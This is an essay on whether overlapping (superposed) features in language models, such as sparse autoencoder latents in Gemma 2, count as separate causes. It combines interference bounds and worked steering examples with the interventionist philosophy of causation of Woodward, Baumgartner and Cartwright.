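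The three directions in the plane meet the bound exactly. Each of the six ordered pairs has squared overlap 1/4, so the total is 6 × 1/4 = 1.5, which equals the bound of 3(3 − 2)/2.

Dividing the bound by the number of ordered pairs, d(d − 1), gives a minimum for the average squared overlap. At least one pair must be as large as the average, which gives the Welch bound:

largest |⟨wᵢ, wⱼ⟩| ≥ √((d − m)/(m(d − 1)))

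The figures below are based on a real example. Miller and colleagues attached an autoencoder with 65,536 latents to Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google DeepMind. The company's technical report, *Gemma 2* (2024), gives the width of the model's layers as 2,304. The figures are simple calculations from these two numbers and treat each latent as a feature with a direction of length 1.

| | Three directions in a plane | 65,536 latents, width 2,304 |
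| --- | --- | --- |
| Minimum total squared overlap | 1.5 | about 1.8 million |
| Minimum per feature, on average | 0.5 | 27.4 |
| Minimum for the worst pair | 0.5 | 0.0205 |

An overlap of 0.0205 corresponds to an angle of 88.8 degrees, which is nearly perpendicular. Adding one unit of a typical direction changes another latent's read-out by only about 0.02, up or down. But there are 65,535 other latents, and the squares of these changes add up to at least 27.4 on average, while the square of the intended change is 1. If the overlap is evenly spread, the target latent accounts for at most 3.5 per cent of the total squared change in the read-outs.

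Choosing directions more carefully than at random would hardly reduce the total squared overlap. For random directions, the expected total per feature is (d − 1)/m, or 28.4, which is only slightly above the minimum. Careful choice could do more to reduce the largest overlap between any two directions. Among 65,536 random directions, that would be roughly 0.13, more than six times the Welch bound.

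Decoder directions may also be much less evenly spaced in trained dictionaries than in random ones. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) distinguishes isolated latents, which have few nearby decoder directions, from crowded ones, which sit in dense clusters. It proposes that steering a crowded latent pushes a model past a behavioural threshold, such as refusing a request, at a much lower strength than steering an isolated one. This would make sense if steering one member of a cluster also raised many of its neighbours. But the bounds can't be used to tell which latents cluster together or how much the overlap affects the output. Miller and colleagues derive a separate bound for the effect on the output.

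### How sparsity and thresholds hide interference

If all 65,536 features were active at once, with values of 1 or −1 at random, interference would typically disturb each simple read-out by about √27.4, or 5.2, compared with a signal of 1, making the read-outs useless. But Miller and colleagues' autoencoder allows only 20 latents to be active at once. With 20 active features of the same size, the typical disturbance is √(20 × 0.0205²), or about 0.09. Even if all 20 pushed a read-out in the same direction, with overlaps of 0.0205 each, they would move it by only 0.41.

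A ReLU removes any remaining interference that pushes an inactive feature's read-out below zero. Elhage and colleagues found that this kind of interference doesn't increase the loss in their toy networks when a single feature is active, which helps explain why the trained networks tended to have negative overlaps where possible. A negative bias, which subtracts a constant before the ReLU, can also remove small positive interference, but Shi and colleagues note that the bias shrinks active features too.

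In the pentagon that Elhage and colleagues found in their toy networks, for example, five feature directions lie 72 degrees apart in a plane, so each has an inner product of 0.31 with its two neighbours and −0.81 with the other two. If feature 1 is active at 1, its neighbours' read-outs are 0.31. Subtracting 0.31 from every read-out before the ReLU brings the neighbours' read-outs to zero and leaves feature 1 at 0.69, which a later layer can scale back up.

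This threshold works only for values in the range it was tuned for. If a researcher steers feature 1 up to 3, the neighbours read 0.93, and 0.62 of that gets through the threshold. Leakage can therefore be absent at low strengths and appear quickly at higher ones, so finding no side effects at one strength is weak evidence about a much higher one. In a layer like Gemma's, a threshold of 0.3 would block nearly all the interference from 20 active features, but steering with a strength of 20 would move a typical read-out by 0.41, and thousands of inactive features could cross the threshold together.

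Interference that leaves a read-out below the ReLU's threshold can also matter on other texts. In the three-feature example, adding 2w₁ while feature 2 is active takes the third read-out to −3/2. The ReLU outputs zero, so feature 3 seems unaffected. If the researcher applies the same steering to a text that also activates feature 3 at 1, the third read-out is −1/2 and the ReLU still outputs zero, whereas without steering it would output 1/2. A test that used only texts without feature 3 would miss this effect.

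### Adding a vector, clamping a read-out and editing a latent

Adding the vector δw₁ raises the first read-out by δ and changes every other read-out by δ times its overlap with w₁. This is a soft intervention, so the first read-out still depends on the input.

Clamping a read-out fixes its final value. The shortest vector that makes the first read-out equal to c is (c − r₁)w₁. In the three-feature example, when only feature 2 is active at 1, the first read-out starts at −1/2, so setting it to 1 takes 1.5 units of w₁. The new read-outs are (1, 1/4, −5/4). Feature 2's read-out has fallen by three quarters, whereas adding one unit of w₁ would have lowered it by half.

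Directional ablation is clamping with c = 0, and it can alter the activations even when the ablated feature is off. If only feature 2 is active, ablating feature 1 adds half a unit of w₁, which lowers feature 2 from 1 to 3/4. If features 1 and 2 are both active at 1, ablating feature 1 subtracts half a unit of w₁ and produces the same activations, ½w₁ + w₂. Ablation therefore deletes the information about whether feature 1 was present, but the resulting activations are those that represent feature 1 at half strength.

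Editing a latent is closer to adding a vector than it may appear. *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026), which studies models that control robots, writes the edit as

h′ = h + Dec(z′) − Dec(z)

where z is the list of latent values before the edit, z′ is the list after it, and Dec converts a list into activations. If Dec is linear, changing one latent just adds a multiple of its decoder direction. *Strength Controls Change How Interventions Compare Across Sparse Autoencoder Codes* (2026) applies the same idea to a group of latents, whose values it copies from one sentence to another. Both methods keep the part of the activations that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct. If a researcher passes on Dec(z′) alone, she also introduces the reconstruction error.

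Such an edit leaves the other latents unchanged in the list z′, but later layers receive only h′. Suppose the latents' directions are w₁, w₂ and w₃, and only the second latent is active, at 1. Setting the first latent to 1 adds w₁ and makes the list (1, 1, 0), but a later layer that uses inner products and a ReLU still gets (1/2, 1/2, 0), as it would with plain steering. An edit can therefore change only one latent in the autoencoder's list and still change more than one of the values that later layers compute.

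As *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) explains, setting a latent to zero subtracts its current value times its decoder direction, so the edit tests what the latent adds to the activations, not what makes it active. How much of a feature the edit removes depends on the encoder. Suppose features 1 and 2 both have a value of 1. If the encoder recovers (1, 1, 0), setting the first latent to zero removes feature 1 completely. A simple ReLU encoder gives (1/2, 1/2, 0), so the same edit removes only half of feature 1. If feature 1 is off and the encoder correctly gives it a value of zero, the edit changes nothing, unlike directional ablation.

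| Aim, with only feature 2 active at 1 | Vector added | Read-outs after | Feature values after, if feature 3 is off |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Add one unit of feature 1 | w₁ | (1/2, 1/2, −1) | (1, 1, 0) |
| Clamp read-out 1 at 1 | 1.5w₁ | (1, 1/4, −5/4) | (3/2, 1, 0) |
| Set latent 1 to 1 | w₁ | (1/2, 1/2, −1) | (1, 1, 0) |
| Set read-outs 1 and 2 to 1 | 2w₁ + w₂ | (1, 1, −2) | (2, 2, 0) |

The last two rows suit different purposes. Editing the latent gives the right feature values if the latents match the features. The corrected vector gives the right simple read-outs for features 1 and 2, but it disturbs feature 3 more. Clamping also brings the first read-out to 1, with a total squared change of 1.125 in the other read-outs. The corrected vector doubles that total to 2.25, all of it in feature 3's read-out.

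*Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) defines collateral damage as the expected squared change along directions other than the target. Its method gives the activations a chosen alignment with the target, keeps their length fixed, and minimises a weighted version of this damage. The weights come from activations on ordinary text, so changes along heavily used directions count for more. If directions are evenly spread and equally important, as in the plane, no choice of vector does less damage on average than plain steering. When they are uneven, the method can help by shifting the disturbance to directions where it is expected to matter less.

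Setting one feature can affect another even when their directions are perpendicular, because it can change the length of the activation vector. Gemma 2 normalises the input to each sub-layer, which involves dividing the activations by a measure of their overall size. Suppose only one feature is active, at a value of 1, and a researcher adds one unit of a second, perpendicular feature. The activation vector becomes √2 times as long, so after normalisation the first feature is 71 per cent as strong as before. Rescaling the steered activations to their original length has the same effect.

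## The view that modularity holds because the network's units are modular

One response to the problem of overlapping features is that the problem comes from how researchers describe a network, and that the network itself is perfectly modular. A network consists of units that each compute a fixed function of their inputs. Overwriting one unit's value doesn't change the function any other unit computes, whatever the angles between the feature directions.

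### The network as a causal model

*Certified Interventional Fidelity* states the formal version as a triple (U, V, F). For the three-layer network described earlier, U contains the input X, V contains the variables the network computes (H₁, H₂ and Y), and F contains their equations. A researcher can change F by setting a neuron to zero, replacing a group of neurons with a simpler function, or patching an activation (copying in its value from a run on another prompt).

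Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Abstraction*, give a more general definition. Their causal model has a set of variables, a range of values for each, and one mechanism per variable, which fixes its value given the values of the others. The causal arrows follow from the mechanisms, because Y is a parent of X if changing Y alone can change what X's mechanism returns. They also define an operation that turns an old mechanism into a new one, which suits steering. If F_h is the mechanism for a layer's activation vector h, steering along w₁ replaces it with

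F_h + δw₁

and every other mechanism stays as it was.

Geiger and colleagues pick out two properties that make hard interventions modular. Interventions on different variables give the same result in either order, and a second intervention on the same variable erases the first. For example, it makes no difference whether a researcher sets neuron 1 or neuron 2 first, and if she sets neuron 1 to 3 and then to 4, it ends up at 4. Individual activations, orthogonal directions and whole components all count as separable parts in this sense. (Steering has only the first property, since adding 3 and then 4 adds 7.)

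### Why overlap makes no difference to the units

Hausman and Woodward's equation version of modularity requires the other equations to hold only under interventions within some range of values. In a network, they hold even when a researcher sets any group of activations to any values the computer can store. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, note that researchers can intervene at any point in the network with arbitrarily high precision. The equations also hold during self-repair, in which later components compensate for an ablated one, because the compensation changes those components' values but not their equations.

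The units are also independently fixable, even where the read-outs are not. With three feature directions in a plane, no activation vector gives all three read-outs the value 1. But if the next layer has three neurons that each compute one read-out and apply a ReLU, a researcher can overwrite all three neurons with 1, although no change to h could produce that combination. This is possible because each neuron's value is stored separately, and the read-outs constrain each other only as functions of h.

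Steering also meets Woodward's definition of an intervention if the variable is the whole vector h. When a researcher adds w₁ to h, the change can reach the output only through h. The same edit is fat-handed only as an intervention on a single read-out. Superposition therefore gives no reason to doubt the claim "adding this vector at this layer made the model answer in French". Calling the vector "the French feature" is a problem because it attributes the effect to a single read-out.

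Patching supports claims of the same kind. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* scores a patch by how much of a behaviour it restores:

recovery = (g_patched − g_corrupted) / (g_clean − g_corrupted)

Here g measures the behaviour, such as how strongly the model prefers the right name to a wrong one. The clean prompt produces the behaviour, the corrupted prompt disrupts it, and the patched run uses the corrupted prompt with some activations copied from the clean run. If g is 3 on the clean prompt, −1 on the corrupted one and 2 after patching, recovery is 0.75. The paper limits recovery scores to between 0 and 1, averages them over a stated distribution of prompts and interventions, and gives a confidence interval for the average. A researcher can therefore measure how much a set of activations contributes to a behaviour without deciding what those activations represent.

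This exact modularity holds for interventions on activations, but not for edits to weights. A language model applies the same weights at every position in a text, so changing one weight changes the equations at all of them.

### A condition that every program meets

The same argument applies to a spreadsheet, a chess program, or an untrained network with random weights, because each computes stored values from other stored values by fixed rules. Unit-level modularity therefore can't count in favour of any particular explanation of what a trained network does. Woodward complained in 2002 that psychologists rarely had evidence for the separate boxes in their diagrams. His complaint mattered because those boxes might not have been separate, whereas a network's neurons are bound to satisfy modularity.

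Unit-level modularity also gives no reason to prefer one description of a network over another. Geiger and colleagues define a bijective translation as a one-to-one change of variables, such as a rotation. In their example, a small model rotates two on/off inputs by 20 degrees, stores the result in two units, then undoes the rotation to work out whether both inputs are on. Each unit mixes the two inputs, but rotating the stored values back gives new variables that each hold just one. Both descriptions are fully modular, though the calculation is much easier to follow using the new variables.

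When features overlap, what it means to remove one can depend on the choice of description. Suppose features 1 and 2 in the plane are both active at 1, so h = w₁ + w₂. If a researcher uses w₁ and w₂ as axes, setting the first coordinate to zero leaves w₂. If she uses w₁ and the direction perpendicular to it, setting the first coordinate to zero leaves ½w₁ + w₂, which is the result of directional ablation. Each edit is a hard intervention in a perfectly modular model, so modularity doesn't determine which one removes feature 1.

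Geiger and colleagues accept that, in an obvious sense, researchers already know all the low-level causal facts about a network. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare this knowledge to that of a physicist who knows every fundamental particle and force and can move each atom at will, but might still have no idea why it rained.

Defenders can fairly say that the guarantee is still useful. When a biologist disables a gene and gets a surprising result, her map of the gene network may have been wrong, or the network may have reorganised. The equations of a neural network's units can't reorganise during an experiment, so if an explanation predicts the wrong result for an intervention, either the explanation is wrong or the researcher mistranslated it into activations.

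### From vectors to concepts

Researchers usually make claims about vectors to learn about concepts or goals. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that refuses a request. The refusal might depend on a representation of toxicity, or on something superficial that tends to accompany toxicity, such as the mention of a demographic group.

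Suppose adding a certain vector makes the model refuse. This causal claim is true whether the vector represents toxicity or the mention of a particular group, but the two interpretations predict different behaviour on other prompts. If the vector represents toxicity, the model should answer a harmless question about the group and refuse an abusive request that mentions no group. If it represents the mention of the group, the model may do the opposite. Adding the vector to one prompt does not show which interpretation is right.

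Mueller and colleagues treat the network's computation graph as its full causal graph, but they point out that directions not aligned with neurons are not easy to extract from it. Researchers find these directions with external tools, such as classifiers and autoencoders. A defender of this view can make such a direction a variable by using it as an axis, but the effect of setting that variable then depends on the other axes, as it did for h = w₁ + w₂.

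### Woodward on the choice of variables

Woodward's standards for high-level variables require more than modular units. In *Downward Causation and Levels*, he says that setting such a variable must have the same effect however its value is realised. For example, many arrangements of molecules give a gas the same temperature, and almost all of them have the same effect on its pressure. If the effect depended on the arrangement, temperature would not count as a cause of pressure.

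Total cholesterol is a standard example of a variable that fails this test. Someone can raise it by raising either of two kinds of cholesterol, which may affect heart disease differently, so the effect of raising the total can depend on which kind rises. *Well-Defined Interventions and Causal Variable Choice* notes that this ambiguity would remain even without confounding or random error.

The first read-out in the plane has the same defect. Both w₁ and 1.5w₁ + w₂ give it the value 1. After the ReLU, w₁ gives (1, 0, 0) and 1.5w₁ + w₂ gives (1, 1/4, 0). If a later layer uses feature 2, the effect of setting the first read-out to 1 depends on which vector the researcher chose.

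Individual neurons avoid this ambiguity, but there are very many of them. A few high-level variables can stand in for many low-level ones when they meet Woodward's condition of conditional independence. This means that once interventions have fixed the high-level variables, any further change in the low-level ones that is consistent with those values makes no difference to the outcome. In a gas, a few quantities such as temperature and pressure can replace more than 10²⁴ numbers describing the molecules.

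A researcher would like to similarly replace the 2,304 activations in a layer of Gemma 2 with a few feature values. To test whether this works, she could vary the activations in every way that leaves those feature values unchanged and see whether the output changes. The output will change if interference from other features affects it.

Claims about units or vectors can still be true. Woodward (2018) argues in *Explanatory Autonomy* that causal claims can all be true by the minimal interventionist standard and still differ in stability and proportionality. A claim is proportional, roughly, if it cites the detail that makes a difference to the effect and leaves out the rest. A claim about the effect of one exact activation vector may be true but hold on only a single prompt, and most of the vector's 2,304 numbers may be irrelevant to the effect.

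### Whether better variables solve the problem

Defenders can accept all of this and reply that the difficulty is in choosing variables and has nothing to do with causation. Total cholesterol doesn't refute interventionism, because researchers can measure the two kinds separately. *Your Causal Variables Are Irreducibly Subjective*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues more generally that causal inference must start with well-defined variables and cannot supply or validate them itself.

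"Irreducibly subjective" seems too strong for neural networks, since experiments can expose a bad choice of variables. Geiger and colleagues treat each proposed division of a network into features as a hypothesis that experiments can refute. In one example, they use a small network trained to output "true" when two pairs of objects are both matched or both mismatched, and "false" otherwise. The obvious method is to check each pair and then compare the answers. Inspecting the weights doesn't reveal whether the network does this, but researchers can learn a rotation of its activations under which its responses to interventions match that method. Such a match is a weaker standard than full modularity.

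I think the defenders' reply works against the charge that superposition breaks modularity, at least for the units.

But changing the variables may not be as easy for superposed features as it was for cholesterol, because no linear change of variables can give each feature its own coordinate when there are more features than dimensions.

Keeping the overlapping read-outs as variables doesn't help, because they fail the test that the order of clamping should make no difference. Suppose h starts at zero in the plane, and a researcher clamps the first read-out at 1 and then the second, using the shortest vector each time. The read-outs end up at (1/4, 1, −5/4). In the reverse order, they end up at (1, 1/4, −5/4). She could make the order irrelevant for two of the features by adjusting each vector to leave the other read-out unchanged, but she couldn't do this for all three. Geiger and colleagues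 also allow non-linear translations, though someone would have to find one that worked.

Philosophers also disagree about whether interventionists can say what makes a high-level variable good. Franklin-Hall (2016), in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's Variables Problem*, tests proposed standards by looking for unsuitable variables that meet them. One proposal requires the causes in an explanation to exhaust the possibilities. Franklin-Hall argues that this favours explanations so general that they are nearly vacuous, and that requiring proportionality and balancing exhaustiveness against stability doesn't solve the problem.

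For a given prompt, let S be 1 if a language model's final-layer activation vector makes the next word French, and 0 otherwise. Every way of setting S to 1 has the same effect on whether the next word is French, and once S is fixed, no other fact about the vector affects that outcome. S therefore passes both of Woodward's tests for this outcome, but "the model wrote a French word because S was 1" explains almost nothing. Researchers could exclude S by requiring a feature to account for several outcomes, such as the model's spelling and punctuation as well as its next word. They would have to defend that requirement on grounds other than the modularity of the units, because S is a function of perfectly modular units.

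## The view that overlapping features are not separate causes

A second position accepts that a network's units are modular but denies that features in superposition are separate causes. The argument for it has five steps:

1. Feature i causes an output only if some possible intervention on i would change that output. An intervention on i must reach the output, if at all, only through i.
2. Any change to the activations that moves feature i's read-out also moves the read-outs of the features that overlap with it.
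3. Some of those other read-outs affect the output by routes that bypass i.
4. So every manipulation of i is fat-handed, and nobody can intervene on i alone.
5. So the claim that i causes the output is unsupported, false or ill-defined.

The three endings in step 5 differ in strength. "Unsupported" means that evidence is lacking, and a better experiment might supply it. "False" follows from Woodward's 2003 definition of a cause if no intervention on i is possible. "Ill-defined" follows from a 2008 remark by Woodward, which Baumgartner quotes in *Rendering Interventionism and Non-Reductive Physicalism Compatible*. According to that remark, a causal claim is illegitimate if the interventions it requires are impossible for logical or conceptual reasons.

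### Causes that nobody can change alone

Step 1 has already caused trouble in the philosophy of mind. Suppose someone decides to raise her arm, a brain state realises the decision, and the arm goes up. Many philosophers hold that the decision is not identical to the brain state but supervenes on it, meaning that the decision cannot change unless the brain state does. Baumgartner, in *Interventionism and Epiphenomenalism*, argues that under Woodward's 2003 definitions the decision cannot cause the movement, because an intervention on the decision has to be independent of every cause of the movement that lies on another route. The brain state is such a cause, and it changes whenever the decision does. Baumgartner doesn't believe the conclusion and takes the argument as a reason to give up one of its premises.

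Leaving the brain state out of the causal model makes no difference, because Woodward's definition of an intervention covers all causes of the effect, including those the modeller omits. Baumgartner shows that a definition restricted to the variables in the model would lead us to mistake correlations for causes. For example, an experimenter who checks the atmospheric pressure before setting a barometer's dial would count as intervening on the dial if the model left out pressure. Likewise, a researcher who steers towards French can't satisfy Woodward's definition by dropping Paris from her list of features.

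Woodward (2011), in a preprint of *Interventionism and Causal Exclusion*, replied that such arguments are mistaken about what an experimenter should hold fixed. In the amended definition, as Baumgartner reconstructs it, an intervention on X may also change variables related to X by supervenience or definition, and may influence the effect through them, but the experimenter must still control for everything else. For example, someone testing a drug does not try to hold its chemistry fixed while administering it. Woodward (2022), in *Modeling Interventions in Multi-level Causal Systems*, adds that the lower-level realiser is not a confounder.

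Anyone who argues from overlap needs an exemption like this one. Even when feature directions are perpendicular, changing a read-out changes the activation vector h, and h affects the output. Without an exemption for h, step 1 would rule out every feature in every network as a cause, and would also rule out temperature as a cause of pressure. The amended definition allows h to change with a read-out because a read-out is by definition a function of h.

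### Whether the amendment covers other features

The amendment does not obviously extend from h to the other features. In the plane with three directions, adding 2w₁ + w₂ raises the first read-out by 3/2 and leaves the second unchanged, so neither read-out supervenes on the other. They are related only because both are functions of h.

The three read-outs together are a harder case. They add up to zero, so the first can't change unless the second or third does. One could therefore say that the first supervenes on the other two and exempt them both, but the first could then count as a cause of an output that doesn't use it. Suppose the output is the second read-out after a ReLU, and only feature 2 is active, at 1. Adding w₁ lowers the output from 1 to 1/2. If the change in the second read-out is exempt, adding w₁ counts as an intervention on the first read-out, which therefore counts as a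 cause of the output.

Baumgartner raises a similar worry about the amendment in its original setting, where it counts a mental state as a cause whenever intervening on that state changes an effect of its physical base. A structure in which only the brain state caused the effect would give the same results in every possible experiment. Woodward replies that if no possible experiment distinguishes two structures, they do not differ causally. This reply doesn't apply to overlapping features, because experiments can distinguish them. In the example above, adding 2w₁ + w₂ instead of w₁ leaves the output at 1, which shows that the first read-out was not responsible.

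Refusing the exemption also implies that none of the three read-outs is a direct cause of the output. To test whether the first is a direct cause, a researcher must hold the second and third fixed, which fixes the first. The same is true of the other two. But the output is computed from one of the read-outs, so the "false" ending of step 5 can't be right.

It makes more sense to say that these variables don't belong in one causal model, and independent fixability is meant to exclude such sets. *Exclusion Excluded* (Weslake 2024) uses a slightly weaker condition, which requires only that every proper subset of the variables can take any combination of values. The three read-outs on their own meet it, because a researcher can set any two of them freely. Once the model also includes the output, the three read-outs are a proper subset, and they fail the condition because they can't take every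 combination of values. The effect of the first read-out with the other two held fixed is therefore undefined.

### Changing the text instead

Philosophers of science have had a similar dispute about mechanisms. In 2007 Carl Craver proposed that a part belongs to a mechanism if scientists can change the behaviour of the whole by intervening on the part, and the behaviour of the part by intervening on the whole. Baumgartner and Gebharter's *Constitutive relevance, mutual manipulability, and fat-handedness* discusses a mimosa plant, which moves when touched because certain cells release potassium ions, lose pressure and collapse. Nobody can make the plant move in this way without changing those cells, so an intervention on the movement is fat-handed with respect to its parts.

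Baumgartner and Gebharter argue that if whole and part are mutually manipulable and interventions on the whole are fat-handed, the best explanation is that the part helps to constitute the whole. Overlap between features is not evidence that one helps to constitute the other. Steering towards French may raise the read-out for Paris, but the Paris feature is not part of the French feature, and a different vector could avoid the side effect.

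In *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited*, Craver, Glennan and Povich responded to the criticism by treating the phenomenon as a relation between an input and an output, so that a scientist can intervene on it cleanly by triggering the input. In *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation*, Baumgartner and Casini (2025) object that this changes the input but not the phenomenon. For example, tapping a worm on the head changes the input to its locomotion, but changing the locomotion phenomenon itself would require something like rewiring the worm's brain.

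One reply to the argument from overlap is that if "French" is a property of the text, a researcher can change it by translating the prompt and keeping its topic. The translation might also alter the tone or length, but she can check for that by reading it, and the angles between feature directions don't matter. The argument therefore doesn't count against claims such as "the model answered in French because the question was in French."

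An objection similar to Baumgartner and Casini's also applies here, because translating a prompt changes many internal features at once, and the output may depend on any of them. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* defines a counterfactual about an internal component as the output that would have followed if that component had been different and all external factors had stayed the same. Translating the prompt changes the input, which is an external factor, so it does not test this kind of counterfactual.

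Miller and colleagues rewrote school maths problems to use one of twelve male names, then swapped the latent for that name with the latent for another. Rewriting a problem is certain to change the name in it, but swapping latents put the new name into the model's answer only about 62 per cent of the time when they had not penalised overlap. Overlap is only one possible reason for the failures. The result may also depend on how strongly they activated the new latent.

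### Whether every change spills over

Step 2 holds when a researcher steers along a feature's own direction, but not for every kind of change. She can usually choose a vector that changes the feature without changing the other active ones, though she has to know which features are active and what their directions are.

The researcher can't leave every other feature's read-out unchanged if the directions of those features span the activation space, meaning that every vector is a weighted sum of them. No vector except zero is then perpendicular to them all, so any change to the activations moves at least one of their read-outs. In the plane, w₂ and w₃ are enough to span the space. In the Gemma example, the other 65,535 directions would span it unless they all lay in a smaller subspace. Step 2 should therefore read that any change which moves feature i also moves *some* other read-out, and that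 the researcher has a good deal of choice about which.

*Visual Causal Feature Learning* (2014) observes that x and 2x cannot be two distinct causal variables. The same is true of read-outs along exactly parallel directions, because their ratio never changes. Read-outs at any other angle are distinct, but when two directions are nearly parallel, changing one read-out without the other takes a long vector that is likely to disturb many other features. It may therefore be better in practice to treat the pair as a single cause.

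### Whether the spillover affects the output

Step 3 requires the disturbed read-outs to make a difference to the output. Leakage that a ReLU turns back into zero makes none.

The strength of this reply depends on the kind of causal claim. Weslake distinguishes between one variable being a cause of another and a particular value being the actual cause of an outcome. The first kind of claim requires an effect at some setting of the other variables, while the second requires an effect at their actual values. Leakage that stays below the threshold doesn't undermine a claim about what caused a particular output on a particular prompt. It may undermine a general claim about the feature, because the same leakage could weaken the other feature on a text where that other feature is active.

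The autoencoder that Miller and colleagues use allows only 20 active latents. This stricter filter removes weak leakage, but it also means that each latent's activity depends on the others. If a researcher adds a strong vector before the autoencoder, the latent it activates can displace the weakest of the 20, even if their directions are perpendicular.

Machine-learning researchers describe the problem of overlap using the principle of independent causal mechanisms. Miller and colleagues take this principle to imply that intervening on one latent mechanism should not systematically alter the functional form of the others. Strictly speaking, steering changes the inputs to later layers, not their functional form. Miller and colleagues' theorem instead concerns the gap between the effect a feature would have without interference and the effect it has in the model.

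Their idealised steering raises one feature's value by δ and by construction leaves the other features' values unchanged. Interference arises only when the model reads the activations, so the other read-outs change because the target feature's value changed. Since this effect runs through the target feature, it does not make the intervention fat-handed, just as striking a match is not a fat-handed intervention on ignition just because the water later boils.

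This defeats step 3 if "the French feature" means the value that earlier layers write into the activations. In that case, the experiment shows what an extra unit of French would do, including through interference, but it doesn't show that later layers respond to French itself. If "the French feature" means the read-out that later layers use, the change in Paris bypasses it and step 3 still holds.

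For the average feature, Miller and colleagues prove that steering contributes at most

½ ‖A‖² δ² S

to their upper bound on the expected squared gap. Here S is one feature's total squared overlap with all the others, averaged over features, and ‖A‖ is the largest factor by which the map from feature values to output scores can stretch a vector. For the Gemma autoencoder's directions S can't fall below 27.4, so training them to be more nearly perpendicular can lower this part of the bound only so far. The true gap may be much smaller, because the formula gives only a maximum.

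### Manipulations with no definite effect

Even when a researcher can spare the features she cares about, many different vectors will set a read-out to the same value, and they may have different effects. Spirtes and Scheines, in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, call a manipulation of a variable ambiguous if the variable's value leaves the values of its underlying causes open. They give invented figures for total cholesterol, in which one kind, HDL, protects against heart disease and the other, LDL, causes it:

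| HDL | LDL | Total cholesterol | Risk of heart disease |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low | Low | Low | 40% |
| High | Low | Medium | 10% |
| Low | High | Medium | 80% |
| High | High | High | 30% |

Setting total cholesterol to medium can therefore give a risk of either 10 or 80 per cent. The average risk in the imaginary population is about 48 per cent. If half the patients in a trial reached the medium level by each route, researchers would find a risk of 45 per cent and might conclude that total cholesterol has little effect. Spirtes and Scheines warn that nothing in a randomised trial would reveal that the result depended on how patients reached that level. They say that, without more information, the most informative answer is the full range of possible effects.

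The first read-out in the plane is ambiguous in the same way, and averaging over steered prompts can hide the ambiguity, as the trial does.

Ambiguity also depends on the effect in question. In a second example, Spirtes and Scheines change the figures so that both routes to a medium total give a 30 per cent risk of heart disease. Total cholesterol then has a definite effect on heart disease, but still not on another disease that depends only on HDL, where the risk is 20 per cent by one route and 90 per cent by the other. Similarly, the read-out for French might have a definite effect on the language of a model's next word but not on its subject matter.

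A researcher can test for this by setting a read-out to the same value in several ways. Suppose only feature 2 is active, at 1, and she wants to set the first read-out to 1. Adding 1.5w₁ gives read-outs of (1, 1/4, −5/4), and adding 2w₁ + w₂ gives (1, 1, −2). If the output is the first read-out after a ReLU, it equals 1 both times. If the output is the sum of the first two read-outs after a ReLU, it is 1.25 with the first vector and 2 with the second, so setting the first read-out to 1 has no definite effect on it.

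Spirtes and Scheines note that a definite effect of an aggregate variable requires certain probabilities to match exactly, which a standard assumption in causal discovery rules out. In a network, an exact match can be less of a coincidence, since a neuron whose input weights lie along w₁ responds to the first read-out and nothing else in h. But a language model's output depends on many neurons, so researchers can probably expect at most approximate agreement between vectors.

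The argument from overlap is therefore still an objection to drawing conclusions about a feature from one steering vector. The result of steering with that vector supports a claim about the vector on the prompts tested. It supports a claim about the feature's read-out only to the extent that other ways of producing the same read-out have the same effect on the output in question.

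## The view that causation does not need modularity

The argument against overlapping features assumes that a cause must be something one could, at least in principle, change by itself. Nancy Cartwright rejects this. She agrees that experiments are easier when a researcher can change one cause without changing the others, but she thinks many ordinary systems contain causes that nobody can change in this way. If she is right, the side effects of changing a feature make it harder to measure what the feature does, but they are no reason to deny that it has effects.

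### A private cause for every effect

Cartwright argues against the claim that every effect in every causal system has a private cause, represented by a u in her equations. She calls a linear, deterministic system with such causes "epistemically convenient" if the u's vary independently, in any combination, and none is always zero.

The name refers to how easily an experimenter can test causal claims about such a system by varying one u at a time. Cartwright proves that a complete set of causal hypotheses about the system is correct if it predicts the results of all such variations. As Cartwright notes elsewhere, the right kinds of variation need only be naturally possible, even if nobody can set the u's at will.

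If a layer's feature directions are all perpendicular, steering gives each read-out a cause that affects no other read-out. No set of steering vectors can do this when the layer has more features than dimensions.

### The toaster and the carburettor

Cartwright's main counterexample is a toaster. Heat expands a sensor until it touches a plate and completes a circuit. An electromagnet then attracts a catch, which releases a lever. The lever pushes the toast rack open and breaks the circuit. Because a bolt joins the rack to the lever, nothing in the working toaster moves the rack without also moving the lever, yet the lever's movement causes the rack to move.

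Cartwright denies that modularity can be rescued by treating the bolt as the rack's private cause. She replies that the bolt is part of the reason why the toaster obeys these causal laws, not one of the causes within them. Even if it were a cause, it would have to vary independently of the toaster's other design features. In toasters that match the design, the bolt is always in place. A real factory will produce some toasters with loose bolts, but those toasters may tend to have other faults too.

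She also points out an odd consequence for a device with a cover so tight that nobody can reach one step inside without disturbing all the others. If causation required modularity, either nobody could build this device or its steps would not be causally related, even if they looked like causes and effects.

Cartwright's *Causation* adds the example of a carburettor, which mixes petrol with air for a car's engine. The causal laws that govern the airflow, the air pressure and the supply of petrol all depend on the shape of one chamber. Widening the narrow part of the chamber would let more petrol through, but it would also change the drop in air pressure that sucks petrol out of the nozzle, so it would probably be counterproductive. Engineers could give each causal connection its own hardware, as in a circuit diagram that Judea Pearl uses to illustrate modularity, but this would waste space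 and materials.

Superposition saves dimensions by making features share them, much as the carburettor's airflow and air pressure depend on the same chamber. If the airflow and air pressure are causes despite this shared dependence, then sharing dimensions is not enough to stop features from being causes.

### A test mistaken for a definition

Cartwright suggests several reasons why people might believe that all causal systems are modular. They may have treated a good test of causation as its definition, an explanation she credits to the philosopher Arthur Fine. In *Against modularity, the causal Markov condition, and any link between the two* (Cartwright, 2002), she compares this to defining length as what a ruler can measure and concluding that molecules have no size. She also suspects wishful thinking, since causal inference would be easier if every system were epistemically convenient.

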